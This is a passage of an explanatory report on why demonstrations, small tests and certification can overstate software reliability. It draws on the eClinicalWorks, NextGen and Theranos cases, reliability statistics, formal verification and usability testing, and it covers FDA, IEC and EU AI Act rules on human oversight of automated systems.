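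NextGen paid $31 million in 2023 to settle false claims allegations. It denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid long and costly litigation, according to Commins (2023) in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations*. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* notes that there was no determination of liability.

Both lawsuits came from people who worked with medical records, not from the certification testers. A software technician who had worked for New York City sued eClinicalWorks, and two nurses who used NextGen's system in South Carolina's prisons sued NextGen. The government alleged that both companies paid for recommendations, so buyers who asked existing customers about the software may also have been misled. It said that eClinicalWorks paid customers up to $250 to act as references and labelled those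 who would not speak well of the product "not referenceable".

### The Theranos demonstrations

Theranos claimed that it could run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a finger. Its own analyser, the Edison, never ran more than twelve kinds of test on patients' blood, and the company ran others on other manufacturers' machines.

The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), an appeal court's account of the evidence, describes how Theranos staff put important guests in a room with one of the company's devices and led them to believe it was testing their blood. The device was actually running a "null protocol", a program that tested nothing, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines.

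Daniel Edlin, a former project manager who organised such visits, told the jury that a customised "demo app" had "shielded protocol failures from the client", according to The Almanac (2021). The failures were silent by design, because the interface hid the errors that an investor would have wanted to see. CBS News' *Theranos Trial* reports that prosecutors also showed a 2013 email in which managers told Edlin to change or remove some results from demonstrations.

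Under cross-examination, Edlin said that the null protocol was for guests who wanted to see the machine or its graphics without having their blood drawn, and he denied that anyone was trying to deceive visitors. The defence also pointed out that sending samples to the company's laboratory matched the plan for its first shops, where staff would take blood and ship it elsewhere. Edlin's explanation could fit guests who only wanted to look at the screen, but it does not fit the court's description of guests who gave blood and believed the device was testing it.

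Having a second sample tested at an ordinary laboratory might not have told a visitor whether the Theranos device worked. The two results might have agreed because Theranos might have used an ordinary machine too. To be sure the device had produced the result, the visitor would have had to watch the blood go into it and stay there until the result came out.

Theranos's internal tests were more informative. Before testing patients' blood, laboratory staff ran a sample of known concentration and checked the machine's result against the known value. Former employees testified that the Edison often failed this check, and one put the failure rate at about one in four. Laboratories must also pass proficiency tests, which are meant to give a neutral measure of quality. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these on other makers' machines while using its own for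 patients' samples. Good scores on those tests were therefore not evidence that the Edison was accurate. The appeal court thought that parts of the former directors' testimony should have gone through the stricter rules for expert evidence, but found that any error was harmless.

The jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, and could not agree on three others. A separate jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, on all twelve counts. Prosecutors alleged seven kinds of deception, including the demonstrations, so the verdicts don't show what either jury thought of the demo app. The appeal court upheld the convictions. Balwani petitioned the US Supreme Court, which scheduled the case for its conference of 28 September 2026.

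| | What observers saw | What they could not see | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | Correct codes for sixteen drugs | Whether it could find any other code | Settlement, no finding of liability |
| NextGen | Required functions working with an undisclosed add-on | What the record system could do alone | Settlement, no finding of liability; company denied the allegations |
| Theranos | A device that seemed to be testing blood | Device errors, and which machine produced the results | Convictions for defrauding investors; Balwani also convicted of defrauding patients |

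### Honest demonstrations mislead too

A demonstration can give a false impression even when nobody cheats. In *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky describes showing executives a web project whose code was almost complete but whose graphics were still plain. They spent the meeting complaining about how it looked. Spolsky concluded that people who don't program judge progress by the screen, so they think software with a beautiful screen is nearly finished, although most of the work is in the code underneath. He advised making screens look only as finished as the code behind them. He based this on his experience as a consultant, not on an experiment, but his account fits the cash-machine studies, in which appearance influenced people's judgments of other qualities.

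The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby uses the term *success bias* for people's tendency to judge a system by the occasions when it works. Presenters naturally rehearse, find out what crashes, and show something else. Suppose a program has 100 functions and 20 of them are broken. An audience that picked 15 at random would have only about a 3% chance of seeing no failure, but a presenter who had tried them all beforehand could show 15 working ones every time. A flawless demonstration is therefore strong evidence that the program works well if the functions were picked at random, but almost no evidence if the presenter chose them.

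### What thirty flawless trials can prove

Even fair tests can miss a defect more often than most people expect. If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails one time in twenty therefore has a 21% chance of completing thirty demonstrations without a failure.

To rule out a given failure probability, a tester needs enough trials to make such luck unlikely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 minus the desired confidence and solving for *n* gives:

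trials needed = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and every trial has to succeed. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure probability is exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
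| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Used in reverse, the formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure probability after thirty flawless demonstrations. The system may be far more reliable than that, but thirty demonstrations aren't enough to establish it. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates the bound, giving 10% in this case.

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, an article based on a US National Academies study, gives a rounder figure of about 5,000 tests without a failure to establish, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand. It adds that if testers find ten bugs along the way, they need closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure. The ten bugs are evidence about how carefully people wrote the program, and they suggest that more remain, though many programmers would expect to need fewer tests after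 removing them.

All these numbers depend on assumptions that real tests often break. The test cases have to be a fair sample of real use. eClinicalWorks' sixteen drugs were not, and running the same script 3,000 times would have taught its testers nothing about a seventeenth. The cases also have to be independent, so repeating one rehearsed demonstration thirty times may provide little more evidence than doing it once.

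Somebody also has to recognise a failure when it happens. Theranos's laboratory staff could do this because they knew the right answer in advance. A tester who entered 3,000 orders into the VA's hospital record system and counted how many it accepted would have given it a perfect score.

Finally, the software has to stay the same, because a long record of clean tests on one version may be weak evidence about the next. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) cites a US Food and Drug Administration study that attributed 242 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 to faulty software. Of those recalls, 192 came from defects that developers introduced while maintaining the product.

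When its assumptions hold, the formula is useful for planning tests. The Therac-25's counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the overdose at Yakima in 1987 happened because the operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero. If the timing was effectively random, roughly one press in 256 would have coincided with a zero, and testers would have needed 766 presses for a 95% chance of this happening at least once. That many presses would be tedious for a person but easy for an automated test, as long as the test also checked the turntable's position.

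### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be much more reliable than one failure in 10,000 trials. For the most critical systems on airliners, a common target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish that a system meets such a target. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

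Engineers often add a backup, hoping that two systems will rarely fail together. If each fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers can't assume independence for software. Two teams may misunderstand the same requirement or make mistakes on the same difficult case, and measuring how often this happens would take as much testing as before.

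The National Research Council describes how, in September 2004, the air traffic control centre handling high-altitude flights over southern California lost voice contact with aircraft because a countdown timer in its software reached zero and shut the system down. A backup took over but failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close to one another at least five times. Engineers knew about the bug, and the authorities had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until the bug could be fixed, but staff had not done so. A demonstration shorter than the countdown would not have revealed the bug.

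Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose the testers begin with no opinion about the failure rate, so that they treat every rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

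After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. A test can therefore support strong claims only about periods much shorter than the test itself.

Testers who already have good reasons for confidence, such as a very simple design, can justify a higher reliability figure. But to justify a figure of one failure in a billion hours, they would have to be almost that confident before testing, so the tests would add little. Airliner software may still be safe, since a system can be far more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. A large fleet may build up enough flying hours over decades to show that reliability, but passengers bear the risk in the meantime.

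### Making the case explicitly

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a National Academies study, proposed that developers produce direct evidence that a system is safe enough, instead of showing mainly that they followed approved procedures and ran some tests. It found that certification schemes had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and others counterproductive. It cites a radiation therapy machine in Panama whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001, although US regulators had certified it.

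The developer sets out this evidence in a *dependability case*, which has three parts. For the Therac-25, they might have looked like this:

- The *claim* is a property that matters in the real world, such as "No patient receives an X-ray-strength beam without the X-ray target in place."
- The *evidence* might include tests of the turntable sensor, an analysis of the code, and trials of an independent circuit that cuts off the beam.
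- The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim and states every assumption, for example that a single software error cannot disable both the sensor and the circuit.

An outside certifier should be able to check the case with much less work than it took to write. The case should leave no gaps for the certifier to fill, and its conclusions should not go beyond the evidence. The unexplained probability in AECL's safety analysis would have failed that last requirement, and the decision to leave out programming errors would have appeared as an assumption that somebody had to defend.

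Choosing the right claim is difficult. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software was supposed to prevent the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so it blocked reverse thrust until the wheels turned. The software met its requirement, but the aircraft skimmed over the water without its wheels turning and ran off the end of the runway. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, whose account simplifies the accident, engineers might have caught the mistake if they had written the requirement in terms of being on the ground, because they would then have had to ask whether turning wheels reliably showed that the aircraft was on the ground.

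The article argues that this approach can save money by concentrating work on the properties that matter most. An online shop, for example, could tolerate poor search results as long as it never billed the wrong amount. But developers have to build the case as they design the system, since reconstructing it later is nearly impossible. That makes the method hard to apply to old products and components from suppliers who won't share their code.

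A dependability case can also become a polished document that hides defects. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, a document of the same kind, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, an example of success bias. Outside review helps only if the reviewers look for reasons the claim might be false.

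### Breaking the system on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the system detects it and stays safe. A tester might disconnect a sensor, corrupt a value in memory, or delay a message. Testing this way takes far fewer trials than waiting for a rare fault to occur by itself.

A tester on the Royal Majesty could have unplugged the GPS antenna in harbour and watched the central console. The map would have looked right because the ship was not moving, so the tester would have needed to decide beforehand what counted as a pass, such as a loud alarm on the bridge within a minute. The system would have failed that test, and somebody would probably have found that the alarm was unconnected and that the autopilot did not respond to the receiver's warning.

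The same method could have shown how much the Therac-25 depended on its program. Engineers could have put a radiation meter in place of a patient, made the software request a strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position, and checked whether anything stopped the beam.

Testers can inject only the faults they think of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a machine has ten sensors and each can fail in five ways, there are 50 single faults but 1,125 pairs of faults in different sensors. Fault injection also needs a realistic test rig and can damage expensive equipment. Passing every test doesn't establish how reliable a system is, because the tests don't measure how often each fault occurs in practice. Fault injection also reveals little about a system that correctly follows a wrong specification.

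### Proving that a keypad works

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every possible input. An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, and its number pad is a good example because it is simple and a mistake can kill.

Suppose a pump has ten digit keys, a decimal point and a clear key. There are about 430 million possible sequences of eight presses, and trying one per second would take more than 13 years. A proof can cover them all in a few steps:

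1. State the property: the display always shows exactly the number that the user has keyed in since the last clear, or else an error message.
2. Show that the property holds when the display is blank.
3. Show that if it holds for any display, it still holds after pressing any of the 12 keys.

It then holds after any number of key presses. If the designers wanted no decimals above 100 and made the pump ignore the decimal point there, a nurse who keyed in 100.1 would get 1001. A tester who tried 5.5, 36 and 100 would find nothing wrong, but the proof would fail at step 3, and the prover could then identify the display and key responsible.

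Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used this kind of analysis in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*. They translated the interface software of a real medical device into a mathematical model and tried to prove that it behaved as users needed. They found several design problems with potentially severe consequences. They also used the model to generate key-press sequences to try on the device itself, which guarded against errors in the model.

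A proof that a program is correct applies only when its assumptions hold. In a fault called *key bounce*, a pump counts one press of a key as two. In one case this turned 36 into 366, roughly ten times the intended number. The program in the example above could be proven correct and still do this, because a worn or badly designed key can send two signals for one press. The software correctly adds a six for each signal, and the proof doesn't cover whether the signals match the nurse's key presses.

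To deal with key bounce, engineers can make the pump ignore a second signal from the same key if it comes too soon after the first. If the delay they choose is too short, some bounces get through, and if it is too long, the pump may ignore a real second press and turn 366 into 36. The proof now has to include assumptions about the switch and about how fast people type, which only measurements can support. An upper dose limit would give further protection, but only where 366 is outside the normal range. Usability testing would be needed to find out whether a nurse would notice the extra digit.

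Proofs have also taken a lot of work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that verifying the core of an operating system, 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Better tools have probably reduced the effort since then, and a keypad is much simpler. For a large hospital record system, developers would still have to choose a few critical properties to prove, such as that no order can disappear without an alert.

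### Testing on local data

Mathematical proof is little help in checking a program that predicts illness from patterns in past patients, because no one can write a rule that gives the right answer in every case. The alternative is to run the program on a hospital's own patients and compare its predictions with what happened. Independent tests of this kind showed that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

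A hospital testing a program that alerts doctors to an illness needs people outside the supplier to define that illness, and it should choose the alert threshold before looking at the results. Otherwise staff may settle on whichever definition and threshold make the product look best. The hospital can run the program on old records or let it score current patients without showing doctors the results. Using old records is quicker and cheaper, but they may contain information that would have arrived too late to help.

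Measuring how well a model detects a rare illness is slow. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and a hospital wants to measure that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about 246 patients with sepsis. If 7% of patients develop it, the hospital must follow about 3,500 admissions, which would take almost two years at 2,000 admissions a year. Measuring performance just as precisely in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would take ten times as long, if sepsis is equally common in that group. Small hospitals could pool their data, though a good average across several sites can hide a poor result at one of them. If the supplier changes the model before the study ends, the hospital may have to start again.

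## Testing whether users catch errors, and what regulators require

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients learns how often the model is wrong, but not how often staff would notice. To measure that, testers have to watch people use a system while it gives wrong answers, a situation that ordinary usability tests don't set up.

### What ordinary usability tests leave out

Satisfaction scores can't reveal errors that users didn't notice. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) warns that a person may make several mistakes with a device during a test, notice none of them, and have no complaints in the interview. FDA therefore advises manufacturers to observe how people perform and to use interviews only as a supplement.

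Observing users reveals little about whether they catch errors if the system works properly throughout the test. If nurses are tested on an infusion pump whose dose calculator is always right, a nurse who checks every dose and one who checks none can both get a perfect score.

In its 2016 guidance, FDA defined a *use error* as an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect, that gives the user an unexpected result, and that could cause harm. The definition excluded results caused solely by a device failure. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because the pump miscalculated it has arguably done what the manufacturer expected. FDA recognised that some hazards involve both a device failure and how people use the device, and it told manufacturers to consider rare but dangerous situations. But a manufacturer could probably follow the guidance without ever showing a test participant a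 wrong output.

A short test also gives people little time to become complacent. In *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, a review of several medical usability standards, Strigini and Gadala (2020) warn that a single session, often a person's first with the device, is unlikely to reveal overreliance or automation bias. They recommend that manufacturers also study device logs and users' behaviour after a product goes on sale. Logs can show how often users override a device, but someone still has to check the outputs users accepted to find out which were wrong.

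### What 15 people can reveal

FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Users affected | 15 participants | 45 participants | 90 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 99% | More than 99.9% |
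| 1 in 20 | 54% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 36% | 60% |

FDA supports its minimum with a 2003 experiment in which Faulkner had 60 people use one program. Samples of 15 people found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were presumably the ones the 60 people had run into. A problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60, and it would then not count as missed.

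FDA acknowledges that finding every problem is hard. It calls this kind of testing primarily qualitative because the aim is to find which part of an interface causes trouble and fix it, not to estimate how often the trouble occurs. According to slides on FDA's reasoning published by the National Academies, studies with full statistical power would need hundreds or thousands of people.

Testing with a small group is a sensible way to find a confusing button, but it gives an imprecise estimate of how often users catch errors. If 9 of 15 participants catch a planted error, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

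### A direct test of polish

An experimenter could test whether polish makes people miss errors by building two versions of one decision aid, such as a program that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve. Both versions would give the same outputs in the same words and positions, require the same steps, and be equally easy to read. Only the colours, fonts and graphics would differ. A separate group of people would first confirm that one version looked clearly more polished.

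If a test varies how polished the writing is, the wording has to change, so experts would need to check that both versions make the same claims with the same degree of certainty. Otherwise, a hedge lost in editing could explain the result.

The rest of the test should resemble real work:

- Doctors who would use such a program are randomly assigned one version and asked to approve or correct its prescriptions. Nobody tells them to look for errors.
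- Most outputs are correct, and seeded errors appear about as often as errors do in practice.
- The patients are simulated, but their records contain the information needed to catch each error.
- Participants have realistic time limits and other tasks to do.

The main outcomes are the catch rate, the time taken, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that participants wrongly change or reject. The program should also log which parts of the patient's record participants open. If users of the polished version open fewer parts and miss more errors, that supports the idea that polish reduces checking. If they open as many but still miss more errors, something other than reduced checking must explain the difference.

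False alarms matter because people can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of everything. *Signal detection theory* separates this from the ability to tell right from wrong, which it measures as:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose users of the plain version catch 60% of errors and reject 10% of correct outputs, while users of the polished version catch 45% and reject 5%. Their *d′* scores are 1.53 and 1.52. Both groups can tell errors from correct outputs about equally well, but the polished version makes users more willing to accept any output.

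In 100 cases with 3 wrong outputs, users of the polished version would miss 1.65 errors instead of 1.2, but they would wrongly reject about 5 correct outputs instead of 10. Which version is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed overdose could easily do more harm than several unnecessary changes.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the true catch rates are 60% for the plain version and 45% for the polished one. Experimenters commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

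*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates and *p̄* is their average, 52.5%. The result is 173 people per group, or 346 in total, if each person judges one seeded error. If one case in 30 is wrong, each participant also judges 29 correct ones, for a total of 10,380 judgments.

With 15 people per group, the trial would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the difference, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be very weak evidence that there is no difference. Detecting a smaller drop, from 60% to 55%, would take about 1,530 people per group.

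Experimenters could use fewer people by showing each person several errors. But one person's answers tend to be alike, so four answers from one doctor provide less information than one answer from each of four doctors. Experimenters therefore multiply the number of judgments needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.2, a group would need 277 judgments, which 70 people could provide.

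If each participant sees several errors, those who notice one may look harder for the next, as pilots seem to have done in the flight-simulator studies. The experimenter should therefore report results for the first error separately. Different participants should also see different errors, or the result may apply only to one unusually obvious or obscure mistake.

After launch, a hospital could keep measuring whether staff catch errors by occasionally seeding errors into real work, with a safeguard that removes any missed error before it reaches a patient. This would test staff over months and with real stakes. Because the safeguard could fail, seeding harmless errors would be safer than seeding overdoses, though staff might take them less seriously.

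### Which design changes could help

A user catches an error only if there is some sign of it, the user looks at that sign, and the user recognises the problem and acts. The catch rate is therefore:

chance of a visible sign × chance of looking × chance of acting correctly

Each chance after the first assumes the previous step has happened. In an invented example where the three chances are 50%, 80% and 90%, users catch 36% of errors. Getting everyone to look would raise this to 45%, while making every error visible would raise it to 72%. Training people to be vigilant may therefore achieve little when errors are not visible on the display.

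#### Showing the actual state

A display makes more failures visible if it shows a valve's measured position instead of the last command sent to the valve. The evidence comes mostly from accidents such as the Therac-25 overdoses, but the logic is strong, since users can't notice a failure that leaves no sign. The sign also has to be noticeable, unlike the small "DR" on the Royal Majesty's receiver.

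#### Showing the age and quality of data

Experiments offer more support for this remedy, including the brightness cues that Lee and See describe and the case-by-case ratings that helped Qazi's physicians.

A single overall accuracy figure can have a worse effect. Strigini and Gadala cite research on *probability matching*, in which people who know how reliable an aid is agree with it at the same rate. If an aid answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who always follows it will be right 80% of the time, but someone who agrees with it on a random 80% of questions will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Ratings for individual cases can avoid this problem if they show which answers deserve doubt. They also have to be visible, unlike the quality categories on the Nova Cura's chart.

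#### Getting an independent second reading

A second reading helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The Royal Majesty's autopilot compared two positions, but when the first was wrong, the second was too.

People also tend to miss the same errors. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. If the three people's misses had been independent, the groups would have found about 95%, so some errors are probably hard for everyone to see. The gain from working in groups is still one of the larger measured improvements, but it took three people's time.

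#### Committing to an answer first

A doctor who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the computer's advice will notice when the two differ, and has a reason to investigate. This could especially help catch omissions, since the doctor may have written down something the computer left out. It also makes overreliance easier to measure, because the records show when the doctor changes a right answer to a wrong one.

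In the trials by Biro, Dratsch and Qazi, people could see the advice without answering first, so the trials don't show how well answering first works. It can't help someone who can't answer alone, and it uses up much of the time the aid was meant to save. The doctor may also commit to a wrong answer and then defend it against good advice.

### The case against friction

Extra steps take time, and users may find ways around them. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and a clinic handles 100 cases a day, 3 of them with wrong outputs. If the check raises the catch rate from 45% to 60%, it adds 33 minutes of work a day and catches 0.45 more errors, or about 74 minutes per extra error caught. That is worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but not if it is a misspelt address. If the riskiest tenth of cases contained half of the errors, requiring the check only for those cases would take about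 15 minutes per extra error caught.

The evidence that people avoid tedious steps is mostly indirect. Strigini and Gadala report that users who have to remember many complex passwords often share them or write them on notes, which led the US standards institute to reverse some of its password advice. A login screen can also delay treatment in a medical emergency. According to the guidance that accompanies the standard IEC 62366-1, a slow procedure may lead a well-meaning user to skip steps.

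Friction can also cause errors directly. A nurse who has to type a dose twice has two chances to mistype it, although a computer that compares the entries should catch most slips. Strigini and Gadala warn that making an alarm more sensitive can make users less responsive to it, because false alarms teach them to ignore it. Someone reading a mammogram may also dismiss a correct prompt in an area where the software often gives false ones.

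Some obstacles are worth keeping. Strigini and Gadala point out that making rarely used settings harder to reach can let people use common functions quickly without changing those settings by accident. An extra step makes most sense before an action that is rare, dangerous and hard to undo, such as permanently turning off an alarm. Testers should still measure its effect on the catch rate, because a confirmation box that everyone clicks without reading only adds delay.

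### What the rules require

No major rule described here sets a catch rate that users must reach.

| Rule | Position in October 2026 | What developers have to test or show |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62366-1 | International standard for medical devices | Whether people can use the interface without harmful mistakes |
| FDA's human-factors guidance | Recommendations, revised in August 2026 | How users perform tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm |
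| FDA's decision-support guidance | Recommendations, revised twice in January 2026 | For exemption from device rules, that professionals can review the basis for advice |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law that will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | That people can oversee the system and remain aware of automation bias |

According to Outsourced Pharma (2019), neither FDA nor the IEC standard requires manufacturers to calculate a sample size for usability tests, though studies comparing two designs might benefit from doing so.

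#### The gaps in the medical standards

Strigini and Gadala think it plausible that the IEC standards have reduced risks to patients, but they found important gaps. IEC 62366-1 defines usability as a characteristic of the user interface, which may lead designers to look only there for causes of error. In one example from the accompanying guidance, a user ignores a warning and lets a portable device run out of power because the warning symbol isn't noticeable enough. Strigini and Gadala suggest that earlier false alarms might have taught the user to ignore the warning. In that case, a more prominent symbol could make the problem worse.

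Strigini and Gadala also criticise the line between normal and *abnormal use*. Suppose a nurse widens a monitor's alarm limits because constant false alarms are distracting, and then misses a real emergency. A tester might classify this as abnormal use because the nurse chose to do it, and the standards do not require manufacturers to reduce the risks of abnormal use. They argue that the manufacturer could have reduced the risk by designing an alarm with fewer false alarms.

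These gaps still seem largely open. FDA revised its main human-factors guidance on 3 August 2026, for the first time in a decade. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA's expectations for validation testing did not fundamentally change. According to the consultancy Research Collective, FDA drew its new definitions more directly from current international standards, including IEC 62366-1. The agency now describes abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through the interface.

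FDA's earlier definition referred to violative or reckless use, or sabotage. The nurse in the example was not reckless, so the new wording might make it easier to exclude this kind of behaviour. Exclusion still depends on what the manufacturer could reasonably have done, and a regulator could accept Strigini and Gadala's argument about false alarms. A proposed amendment to the alarm standard, open for comment until January 2019, added terms such as "alarm fatigue", but Strigini and Gadala also wanted examples and possible remedies.

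#### New screens and new algorithms

A second FDA guidance, issued in May 2026, covers how much human-factors information manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device. At a July event, recorded in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave two examples that bear directly on polish:

- The manufacturer of an implanted infusion pump replaces the programmer's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new icons. FDA expects a full report with a new validation study, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of use errors.
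- The manufacturer of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract improves its algorithm but leaves the interface alone. FDA expects only a short conclusion and summary of the human-factors evaluation.

The first example shows that FDA does not treat modernizing a screen as a cosmetic change. The second is reasonable if the only concern is whether people can operate the software. But busy people may check a better algorithm less carefully, so they could catch a smaller share of its errors even though the screen looks the same. The manufacturer would presumably still have to show that the new algorithm detects lesions well, but that doesn't measure how well doctors catch the lesions it misses.

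FDA officials stressed that the guidance determines what manufacturers submit, not what they should test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that companies may now cite an interface's history, complexity and existing protections to argue that they need not submit a validation study. In her firm's experience, reviewers expect to see the results of human-factors studies, so companies should be ready to provide them anyway.

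#### Advice that doctors can review

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, lists four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
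3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends an option.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, instead of relying mainly on them.

AI software that looks for tumours in scans therefore remains a medical device, as does a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. But FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a similar program that estimates longer-term risk. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that FDA warns of automation bias especially when decisions are urgent, which leaves doctors little time to review the software's output.

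The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let professionals do, not how often they do it. Galletta's spreadsheet experiment suggests that people who have access to the basis of an answer may still not use it well. Software that meets all four criteria also falls outside FDA's recommendations for testing medical devices, even if its users catch few of its errors.

#### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

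Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems include many used in medicine, employment and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

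A developer could test awareness with a questionnaire, but even people trained to evaluate AI output critically can miss errors, as the physicians in Qazi's study did. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a stronger test, since it is hard to call oversight effective without knowing how many errors the overseers catch. But the article sets no measure or minimum for effectiveness.

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers it disproportionate. If two people each catch 60% of false matches and their misses are independent, together they would catch 84%. They would probably catch fewer, because two similar faces can fool both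 of them.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can explain automation bias in a manual but does not control how many cases a hospital makes each doctor review in an hour.

Lawmakers have delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 applies the rules from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group.

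European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which will contain requirements and guidance for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. A requirement to test users with deliberately planted errors and report the share they catch would fit within its scope. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation.
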